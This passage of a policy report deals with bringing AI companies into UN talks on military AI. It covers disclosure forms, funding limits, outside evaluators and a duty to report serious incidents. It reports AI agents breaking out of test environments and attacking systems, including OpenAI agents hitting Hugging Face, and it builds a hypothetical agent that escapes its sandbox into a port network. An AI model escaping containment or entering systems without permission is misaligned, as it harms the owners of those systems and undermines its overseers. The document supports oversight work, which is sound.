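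Inspectors would need to know what to look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals, and a laboratory can test a sample for them. States have no comparable list of dangerous AI capabilities. They could start one with the ability to help someone make biological weapons, since these weapons are already illegal and several developers test their models for this ability. Companies could explain which tests give reliable results, and independent scientists could check their answers.

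Developers will probably object to inspections for the same reason the drug industry did. Much of a developer's investment is in one set of weights, which a thief could copy more easily than a strain of bacteria. Managed access would partly address this concern by letting examiners query a model on the developer's machines and see the results without receiving the weights. As in chemical plant inspections, the examiners would need some way to check that the company had shown them the right model.

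The Canberra organisers needed associations to speak for an industry spread across dozens of countries, while a meeting of perhaps a dozen developers could cover most frontier AI. Talks on AI would be easier to organise in that respect, but each absence would matter more. If DeepSeek stayed away, for example, the others might agree on rules that suited closed models.

ICoCA grew because many security firms needed contracts from customers who asked for certification. Government customers have less of this power over large AI developers, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed. The chemical treaty's limits on trade with non-members would also be hard to copy. States could restrict chips or cloud services for countries that stayed outside an AI agreement, but they could not stop those countries from downloading models already public. Poorer states would have good reason to see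 such restrictions as a return of the export controls they opposed in 1989.

Bernauer notes that the states negotiating over chemical weapons were also unsure whether a multinational company's foreign branches were the responsibility of the country where it had its headquarters or the one where they operated. AI companies would raise the same problem. An American developer might run a model in an Irish data centre for a customer in Kenya. If the model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, each of the three governments could say that another should report it. A treaty would have to settle which government is responsible before companies could know where to send their information.

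The largest difference is that states have no treaty obligation, or even a draft of one, for AI developers to help carry out. Chemical companies joined a negotiation that had produced a detailed text, and exporters went to Wiesbaden to discuss laws that already bound them. Frontier developers had no such text or law to respond to in the Geneva exchanges of June 2026.

Private security is the closest parallel for now because that industry also started without a treaty. UNIDIR's proposed framework for companies is at about the stage the private security code had reached before 2010. The code's history suggests that UNIDIR should treat signatures with caution, since more than 700 companies signed the code but only 189 belong to the association that checks compliance. It also suggests that progress will be slow, because the association took 13 years to reach that number, and a frontier model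 can become ordinary within a year.

Governments could copy the chemical trials much sooner. One government and one willing developer could spend a week testing a draft rule on incident reports. The developer would receive a fictional case in which its model had entered a foreign ministry's network, and would have to find the logs, decide what to report and contact the right official. An independent observer could record where the process failed and which information the company refused to share. The government could then publish the findings, without the company's secrets, before diplomats began to negotiate the text.

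## Choosing the companies and handling conflicts of interest

Although a trial of incident reporting needs only one willing developer, most meetings among states need several companies, and whoever chooses them also determines much of what the delegates will learn. Organisers have to decide which kinds of firm to invite, whether to hear from the firms or their associations, and which employees should come. They also have to account for the commercial interests of nearly every guest.

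### Which companies, and who should speak for them

For a briefing on what unreleased models can do, organisers need only frontier developers, who usually hold the test results. For a draft rule on military use, they also need other companies in the supply chain. Suppose the rule requires a log of every target a model suggests. The developer cannot see into a closed military network, and the cloud supplier may store the data without being able to read them, but the defence technology firm can build the log into its software. Delegates who hear only from the developer may conclude that the rule cannot work. For incident warnings, organisers need developers and cloud suppliers, since either may be able to stop an agent that is still running. To hold someone to account, they need the company that made the decision, and perhaps the investors who could have objected to it.

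Firms that test other companies' systems are also worth inviting. UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* quotes David Sully, head of the London testing firm Advai, as telling UNIDIR's 2025 conference that "we see these systems fail all the time". A company selling those systems is unlikely to be so blunt. But testing firms may have a conflict of interest too. Sully also called himself a big supporter of regulation, and new rules would probably bring firms like his more work.

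An industry association is a better choice when a rule would affect hundreds of firms, as a rule on drone components might. It can also collect accounts of failures from its members and present them without names. But it usually cannot say how a particular model did in a particular test, or promise anything on a member's behalf.

The purpose also decides which employee should come. A chief executive can make a commitment, and a lobbyist can say which clause the company would oppose. Neither is likely to know how often a model broke out of a test environment, so a technical briefing needs the engineer who ran the test. Large companies tend to send staff who specialise in diplomacy. Microsoft's speaker in Geneva in June 2026 worked in digital diplomacy, as do both its members of the UNIDIR roundtable. The other two companies on UNODA's list were represented by technical staff. Organisers can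 describe the role they need filled in the invitation and let the company send a lobbyist along with the engineer.

Chinese firms are harder to bring in. The two Chinese members of the roundtable on UNIDIR's public list are academics, who can explain Chinese policy but not DeepSeek's test results. An organiser who wants a Chinese developer should write to China's mission as well as to the company, since the company will probably want its government's approval. Inviting at least two firms would avoid making one represent the whole country, and accepting written answers in Chinese would help engineers who do not work in English. If no Chinese firm attends, an independent laboratory can still download and test a Chinese model with published weights, which it cannot do with a closed American model.

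Publishers of open models need to attend discussions of what happens after a model is released. Otherwise delegates will hear mainly from companies that can cut off a customer, and may write a rule on the assumption that every company can. A host such as Hugging Face can report how often people download a model, but not what they do with it.

Firms from smaller states often adapt another developer's model to local languages and equipment. They may be the first to discover, for example, that the model misreads place names in Amharic or Pashto, an error that a targeting rule would have to take into account. Few of these firms have staff in Geneva, so organisers should offer to pay for travel or provide a video link.

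### Thirty firms apply: an invented example

Suppose 30 fictional firms apply to attend a UN meeting on military AI. Fourteen are American, seven are Chinese, five are from different European states and four are from four other states. Ten of the 30 are frontier developers, of which five are American, four Chinese and one European.

The organisers consider three admission rules. Open registration lets in all 30 firms. A no-objection procedure, like the one that kept Microsoft out of the UN's cyber talks, lets in nine, because one state blocks every American firm and another blocks every Chinese one. A limit of four firms per country lets in 17. Under this rule, the organisers take the first four applications from each country, and for both the United States and China these happen to come from two developers and two cloud or chip suppliers.

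| | Open registration | No-objection procedure | Four per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Defence technology firms | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Testing firms, language specialists and investors | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 17 |
| Minutes for each firm in a 90-minute session | 3 | 10 | About 5 |

In theory, open registration excludes no expertise, but three minutes is barely enough for an introduction, and delegates would have no time for questions. American and Chinese firms would also make up 70% of the companies attending.

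Under the no-objection procedure, two states have each excluded a rival's companies, which removes nine of the ten developers and every cloud and chip supplier. The remaining defence technology firms can describe how a system failed in the field, but they cannot say whether the model's developer had seen the same failure in testing or whether a cloud supplier could have cut off the user. The other 191 states therefore lose most of the information they wanted from the companies.

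The limit per country, though apparently fair, removes all the American and Chinese defence technology firms, which supply two of the world's largest armed forces. It also favours companies with staff who track UN registration dates. A large firm could get round the limit by applying again through a subsidiary in Ireland or Singapore.

Organisers can do better by deciding admission and speaking time separately. They could admit all 30 firms and choose speakers to suit the purpose. For a briefing on capabilities, they might pick two American developers, two Chinese ones, the European developer and a testing firm. Each would get 15 minutes, including questions, and the other 24 could submit papers. UNODA did something similar in June 2026, when registration was open and it chose the introductory speakers, but it did not explain in the agenda how it had chosen them. Publishing the criteria in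 advance would make it harder for a government to claim bias and for a company to win a slot by lobbying.

If states have already agreed on a no-objection procedure, the organisers cannot fix it this way, but they can still hold the briefing separately, at UNIDIR or at a side event.

### Disclosure, access and drafting

UN News reported that Arnaud Valli of Comand AI told the same 2025 conference that his firm was a private company and also sought profit. Delegates need to know about such a conflict of interest, but it is no reason to ignore the speaker.

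UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu invited academics, campaigners and industry to the June exchanges in a single letter, which set no disclosure conditions (Nakamitsu, 2026). Delegates therefore had to find out for themselves what each company sold to armed forces. Ganeeva (2026) studies Microsoft's cooperation with the Israeli government as an example of companies that supply military technology and help shape the rules for it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A delegate who knew this could have asked Microsoft's speaker in Geneva how the company checks what its military customers do, and why a newspaper discovered the recordings before the company did.

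A one-page form would cover most of what delegates need. Each company would list:

- the armed forces, intelligence services and arms makers it has supplied in the past three years, or only their countries if the contracts are secret
- its stakes in other AI companies, and theirs in it
- its payments to UN bodies and to any university, institute or campaign group at the meeting
- its lobbying at home on the same subject.

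Researchers and campaigners should fill in the form too, since AI companies fund some of them. State-owned firms should not be exempt, and neither should HAVELSAN, whose owner is tied to its main customer, the Turkish armed forces.

Organisers should publish companies' papers at least a week before the meeting so that critics can prepare a reply. If a company wants to keep part of a paper confidential, it can publish the rest and describe in a sentence what it left out.

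In June 2026 campaigners had the same right to attend as companies, but fewer resources for doing so. Microsoft employs people to follow UN talks, while a small group in Lusaka may struggle to pay for one flight. Travel grants help, as does alternating companies and critics on the speakers' list. A chair who meets companies in private should offer campaigners as much time and publish a list of all these meetings.

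Asking companies to leave before drafting starts will not work if their employees stay as members of national delegations. States should mark company employees on the list of participants and keep them out of drafting sessions. This would be a real loss for a small delegation whose only technical expert works for a company. The delegation could still phone the expert during a break, and other delegations would at least know whose advice it was taking.

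### Company money in UN work

Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026). This was about 2% of the institute's voluntary contributions, and slightly more than the governments of the United States and Russia gave combined. Microsoft was the only company on the list of donors.

Microsoft's 2% share is too small to give it control of the institute, but the institute will be increasingly tempted to take more company money. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* seeks private-sector donations and puts the institute's needs for 2026 at $16.9 million, compared with donor income of $12 million in 2025. For 2027, UNIDIR projects a deficit of $4.2 million on cautious assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that amount about every 50 minutes. A frontier developer could therefore become the institute's largest donor at very little expense relative to its income.

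The conditions donors attach to their money matter as much as the amount. In 2025, donors tied 44% of their money tightly to particular work and left only 7% entirely free. A company that pays for a particular study influences it by choosing the subject, even if it never touches the text. UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026), for its June conference, set no minimum, offered to show donors' logos on the event page and mentioned no check for conflicts of interest. UNIDIR intended some of the money to help a more varied group of experts attend in person, so a company could end up paying for its critics to travel. That is acceptable as long as UNIDIR chooses the critics and they know who paid.

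UNIDIR already discloses some of its funding where readers will see it. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) names South Korea and Spain as the study's funders on its acknowledgements page, and Microsoft among the supporters of the wider programme.

The United Nations (2015) guidelines on cooperation with business provide a basis for stricter rules. They say that UN bodies should check potential partners, publish partners' names and contributions, and give no company exclusive treatment. UN bodies may not work with makers of anti-personnel mines or cluster bombs. The guidelines cover partnerships, so a firm that only registers for a meeting does not have to pass these checks. But UN bodies may add their own criteria. Without a vote by states, UNODA could already require any company funding its work on military AI to disclose its military contracts first.

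UNIDIR could reasonably accept company money only for general purposes, and none for work on rules that the company would have to follow. It should also cap each company's share of a programme's budget at perhaps 5%. Under these limits, Microsoft could not pay for the framework on industry behaviour, though it could still comment on it. If UNIDIR gave up Microsoft's money, its other 43 donors could replace the 2025 contribution by each giving less than $6,000 more.

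### The tobacco exclusion rule

Health ministries keep tobacco companies at a much greater distance. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) had 183 parties in March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3 requires the parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. They agreed on guidelines for doing so in November 2008, according to TobaccoTactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

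The *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control start from "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. They therefore advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and preferably in public. Governments should refuse the companies' money, partnerships and draft laws, and should not accept a voluntary code in place of binding rules. They should also keep tobacco employees off advisory groups and out of delegations to the treaty's meetings. State-owned tobacco firms face the same restrictions. WHO also distributes a model policy for other UN agencies.

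If UN disarmament bodies had copied these rules, Microsoft could not have spoken in Geneva or founded a roundtable with UNIDIR. Whether the bodies should copy them depends on how similar the two industries' conflicts of interest are.

Tobacco companies have a nearly total conflict of interest with tobacco control, because the policy succeeds when people stop buying their product. Disarmament talks do not aim to end the use of AI. An AI developer loses very little business if its model refuses to help with nerve agents, and it may lose a great deal if the model helps and someone dies. Developers' interests still diverge from the public's on many points, such as how much to spend on testing or how quickly to admit a failure, but they overlap enough for talking with developers to be useful.

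Frontier developers also have a different record from tobacco companies. The guidelines cite a finding, based on the tobacco industry's internal documents, that the industry spent years deliberately undermining governments and the WHO. Nobody has shown anything similar for frontier developers. This is only limited reassurance, because their industry is young and most of their internal documents remain private.

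The need for information is the strongest reason to treat AI differently from tobacco. In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by studying patients, without help from the manufacturers, but outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Even the tobacco rules call for information from the industry. They say governments should require companies to report their production, marketing costs and lobbying. Governments can require this through national law, but the UN's disarmament bodies cannot, so if they excluded developers they would not be able to talk with them or get their data.

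The comparison with tobacco fits some companies much better than others. If states negotiate a ban on a type of autonomous weapon, a firm that depends on that weapon for its income faces the same conflict of interest as a cigarette maker. The comparison goes too far for a firm that sells translation software to a defence ministry, although campaigners who consider the dangers of military AI inherent in the technology would apply it to every military supplier. States should accept only written submissions from the makers of a weapon they may ban. If they do ban it, the UN should refuse to work with those makers, as it already does with makers of mines and cluster bombs.

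States should apply three of the tobacco rules to all AI companies. Company employees should not take part in drafting, companies should not fund work on rules that bind them, and a voluntary code should not take the place of a law. A company that has knowingly misled a UN meeting should also lose its right to speak there for some years.

### What the law stops companies from saying

Even a company that wants to be open cannot tell delegates everything, but the organisers can avoid many refusals by choosing carefully whom they ask and in what setting.

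Military secrecy is the firmest limit on what companies can tell delegates. An engineer who describes a classified contract can go to prison, and a company may not even be allowed to confirm that the contract exists. Chinese firms must follow a broad state secrets law, which China widened in 2024. Delegates should put questions about a particular operation to the government that ran it. They can still ask the company how the model performs in unclassified tests, for example with poor radio links or unfamiliar scripts.

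Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. An American engineer who informally explained a controlled technique to a Z.ai engineer in Geneva could break the law. American export rules generally do not control technology that a company has published, including at a conference open to the public, so an open session can be legally safer than a confidential one. Chinese officials have also complained about these controls. When UNIDIR's 2025 conference asked diplomats how to build trust between countries, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that they needed to define a line of national security for export controls on high technology.

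Trade secrets require more privacy, because under American and EU law a company can lose protection for a secret if it does not take reasonable steps to keep it. A confidentiality agreement with delegates would be hard to enforce, since diplomats generally have immunity from lawsuits. The company can instead show its methods to an independent tester under contract, who reports the results to the meeting. Delegates would learn how often a model helped with a dangerous task without learning how the company had trained it.

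Competition law limits what rivals can say to one another. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately discussed prices, customers or release dates, a competition authority might suspect a cartel. A joint promise not to supply a particular army could count as an illegal boycott, even if campaigners welcomed it. American law gives companies some protection when they petition their own government together, but courts have disagreed about petitions to foreign governments. An official should therefore chair any session between competitors, with a written agenda and minutes, and ask each company separately for its commitments.

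Companies may also use these laws as an excuse not to answer questions. When a speaker refuses, the chair should ask which law applies and whether it would allow a less detailed answer.

### Signs that a safeguard has failed

Outsiders can notice most failures without reading anyone's private messages. Each sign of failure may have an innocent explanation, so they should ask about it before accusing anyone.

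| Failure | Visible sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A company wrote part of the rule | A clause matches the company's submission almost word for word | Both copied an earlier UN text |
| A company hid a military contract | A public procurement database shows a contract missing from the form | The company signed it after the meeting |
| Companies had better access | The chair's list of meetings has ten firms and no critics | No critic asked for a meeting |
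| A donor influenced research | An institute writes about every part of the supply chain except its donor's | It has few staff |
| Organisers chose speakers for show | Speakers answer questions about error rates with statements of principle | The questions arrived the night before |
| A company used the law as an excuse | It withholds a figure that it has already given to investors | Its lawyers did not know about the earlier disclosure |
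| A supposedly independent group spoke for a company | The group repeats the company's argument and does not name it as a funder | They agree, and no money changed hands |

Matching text is the easiest of these signs to check. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared amendments to the EU's draft data protection law with lobbying papers, and found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from companies such as Amazon and eBay. The comparison was possible because the papers had become public. UNODA could compare each draft of a military AI text with the companies' submissions and earlier UN resolutions, then send delegates a list of any sentences that appeared in a company's paper first.

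## Obtaining commitments and checking them

Disclosure forms and drafting rules limit what companies can gain from a UN meeting. Diplomats also have to decide what to ask of companies in return for access, and how to check whether companies have provided it. This could be anything from a speech to compliance with a new law.

### Six results, from a speech to a law

The table orders the possible results from the weakest to the strongest.

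| Result | What holds the company to it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement at a meeting | Its reputation and, in some places, consumer law | Anyone who compares its words with its conduct |
| Written submission | The same, but with wording precise enough to quote | The same |
| Voluntary code | Its own promise, or a contract if a customer writes the code into one | The company, unless the code names somebody else |
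| Regular reporting | Embarrassment if a report is late, vague or missing | Readers who compare years and companies |
| Outside inspection | A contract that gives inspectors access and a right to publish | The inspectors |
| Duty in national law that carries out an international agreement | Fines, court orders or loss of a licence | A regulator and the courts |

Even a statement can have legal consequences. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies partly on a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)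 explains. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested Bonta's claims. If he wins, company lawyers will probably remove specific promises from speeches, including those in Geneva, and diplomats would have to ask for them in writing.

A disarmament treaty normally binds companies only through national law, because only states are parties to it and an international body has no police or courts to use against a company. The chemical weapons treaty works this way. If a government fails to pass the required law, it breaks the treaty, even though its companies have done nothing illegal at home.

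Deep-sea mining is a partial exception. Mining companies sign contracts directly with the International Seabed Authority, which states created under the UN's law of the sea. But each company needs a state to sponsor it, and the arrangement works because states first agreed that the Authority controls the minerals. No UN body controls anything that AI developers need. A treaty on AI would have to rely on national law, and without the United States and China it would leave out most frontier developers.

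### What companies promised and what they did

So far governments have mostly obtained voluntary promises. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

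The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though some of them train few models of their own. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a recognised arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government, the kind of sharing that matters most for security.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, although the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Several companies passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound only because they make neither. The White House had set up no monitoring of its own, so nobody could score the companies much more accurately. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making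 a commitment, listing what they have done about each part of it.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a bolder promise to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models and examines developers' safety practices.

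By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published such a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, and notes that IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of document. The six included all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. DeepSeek had never signed.

Companies promise less in their published frameworks than the Seoul wording suggests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 texts on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores rate what companies wrote rather than what they do. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap is avoidable.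 Most frameworks hedge important steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. It would therefore be hard for an outsider to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

Anthropic, which had the highest score, then loosened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under a policy that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But the change weakens the pledge in a close race, when other countries would most want it to hold.

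According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

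*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) faults the way company pledges work. Companies write them, choose the tests and revise them alone, and when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. A UN body cannot stop a company from changing its policy, but it could ask for 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a commitment, with the old and new wording side by side and a reason for the change. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a record, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from the commitment.

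### Letting outsiders in

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that on 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since begun to provide this access, on different terms.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For example,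 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish.

The consulting firm Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Anthropic pays the firm directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

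METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a staff survey (METR, 2026). A later METR report showed the limits of such reviews. After examining internal data from August to October, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, and that this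 review was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators. His reasons are plausible, but without that evidence readers have to take METR's word for the result.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. An outsider can now say this in public, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. McCandlish promised a company report on how Anthropic's current position compares with the policy.

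OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. This seems right, since OpenAI itself offers the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

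Even with better access, evaluators can prove only a limited amount with a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves in other settings. OpenAI's first assessments cover training and internal use, so disarmament delegates will learn little from them about a model that an army has connected to its own sensors.

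The White House accord of 29 September asks more companies to accept outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory is to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an external auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it requires neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Results from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

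On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by 31 January as well. OpenAI already counts its four evaluators towards the accord. The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because anybody can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor.

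### A duty to report serious incidents

A duty to report serious incidents would be a good first commitment for states to seek. It is narrow, and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for something like it, so their companies would find it awkward to refuse.

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent on 1 March. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters the scheduling system of a port in Senegal, which the navy also uses. It changes nothing. On 20 March an engineer at the company notices the traffic in the logs.

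The engineer first needs to know whether this counts as a serious incident. A workable definition could cover three events: a model enters or damages someone else's system without permission, a thief takes the weights of an unpublished model, or a user gets past the safeguards and obtains substantial help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The port case would count under this definition, although nobody was hurt. California's reporting law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and might not cover it.

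Failures that stay inside a test environment could go into a quarterly count, since urgent warnings might otherwise be overlooked among minor ones. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The definition would leave out mistakes on classified military networks, which the developer often cannot see and few defence ministries would agree to report. States should write this exclusion into the text, so that nobody takes a lack of reports to mean that no mistakes occurred.

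The company should send the same short message to a contact point in Washington and one in Dakar. If it reported only to its own government, which would be simpler, that government might delay the warning or use it for its own purposes. If Senegal has no listed contact, UN staff could pass the message to its mission in New York.

The deadline could be 72 hours after an employee has good reason to suspect an incident, in this case 23 March. The message would give the date, the system, the model, whether the agent was still active, and a phone number for someone who could answer questions. A full report would follow within 30 days. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A 72-hour limit would not be extreme, since New York will require reports within the same period when its law takes effect in January 2027.

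By 20 March, however, 19 days have passed. A deadline that starts at discovery is little use if the company discovers the incident late, as the Medicare case showed, so the duty has to include regular searches of the logs. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, later four. If each incident was in a single transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 3% chance of finding even one. Inspectors need the right to run a search across all the logs. They could also plant a few fake incidents and see how many the company's own search finds.

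Personal data, the model's weights and, if Senegal prefers, the port's name should stay confidential. So should the way the agent got in, until the port has fixed the vulnerability. The dates of the incident, its discovery and the warning should be public, since publishing them reveals no trade secrets. The type of system and whether the company had released the model should also be public. If the company wants to withhold anything else, states could copy METR's right to object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

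A national AI safety institute could check compliance itself, or choose an outside evaluator so that the company does not pick its own. The checker would compare the company's reports with its logs and with incidents that outsiders found. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The proportion of incidents that outsiders find first would show how well the reporting duty was working.

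Now suppose the company says nothing and the port's own staff find traces of the agent. Senegal could proceed in three steps.

1. It sends the company a written question, with a copy to the US government, and asks for an answer within 72 hours.
2. After 14 days without an answer, the UN secretariat publishes the company's name, the date of the question and the words "no reply".
3. After 30 days, the US government uses its own law to demand the logs, if it has such a law and is willing to use it.

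If Washington does nothing, Senegal has only the published list. Even a legal demand may produce little. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, which is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue. A fine that grew each day a company failed to respond would be harder to ignore.

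### A UN role without central oversight

The United States and Russia both oppose central oversight, so an international inspectorate is not feasible for now, but incident reporting could work without one. A UN office could write a common form, keep the list of contacts, forward warnings and publish who has replied, all without authority over any company.

Since the early 1990s, governments have voluntarily reported their imports and exports of conventional weapons to a UN register. No inspectors check the reports, but a reader can compare the seller's with the buyer's. A register of AI incidents could similarly let readers compare the developer's account with the affected country's. Participation in the arms register has fallen far below its peak, so an AI register would need someone assigned to chase late reports.

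The UN could rely on existing reporting duties rather than create its own. A company that must already report to California, New York or the European Union could send the UN a copy without the confidential parts. The penalties would stay in national law, which might make the US government more willing to tolerate the arrangement. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September covers only those two countries. If that channel and the UN used the same basic form, the other 191 UN members could learn of an incident without seeing the secret details.

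UNIDIR could run a trial first. The structured dialogue could then examine the results and decide whether to open the form to every country. The UN's Scientific Panel showed that it can respond to events when it published its first thematic brief, on an AI incident, on 21 September. It could publish similar briefs on the civilian cases in the register and leave the military ones to UNIDIR.

### Judging a dialogue after two years

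Organisers like to report how many companies attended because the number is easy to collect and usually looks good. Seoul's count of 20 signatories also looked good, but less so once people had counted and read the companies' frameworks. A hypothetical comparison of two dialogues shows how misleading attendance figures can be.

| After two years | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that attended | 60 | 9 |
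| Frontier developers that filed both yearly reports | 1 | 6 |
| Delegates' written questions that got a checkable answer | 8 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Typical time from discovering an incident to warning the affected country | Not known | 4 days |
| Incidents that outsiders found first | Not known | 3 of 11 |
| State proposals changed because of evidence | 0 | 4 |

Dialogue B has been more useful to governments, although Dialogue A would look better in a press release. Dialogue B's three late discoveries are a weakness. But delegates know about them only because someone kept count, and a dialogue with no recorded incidents may have no reporting.

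Each test needs a rule for counting answers. The organisers should name the developers they expect to report, so that any absence is visible and a small firm's report cannot substitute for one from DeepSeek or Google. An answer should count only if an engineer outside the company could check it. If a company explains that the law forbids it to answer, the organisers should record that in a separate column.

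Changes to state proposals are the hardest to count, because a government may have planned the change anyway. Sponsors could record their draft before each technical session and, if they alter it afterwards, name the evidence that persuaded them. Suppose a draft requires every developer to switch off a model that an army has misused. If the sponsors hear that nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and therefore limit that clause to hosted models and add a duty to test before publishing weights, the change counts as caused by evidence. If all four changes in Dialogue B had only lightened the companies' duties, delegates should ask whether they had heard enough from the companies' critics.

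The organisers should publish the tests before the first session and ask somebody without company funding to do the counting. They should also ask countries without frontier developers whether they received a warning, an answer or a test result that they could not have got by themselves.
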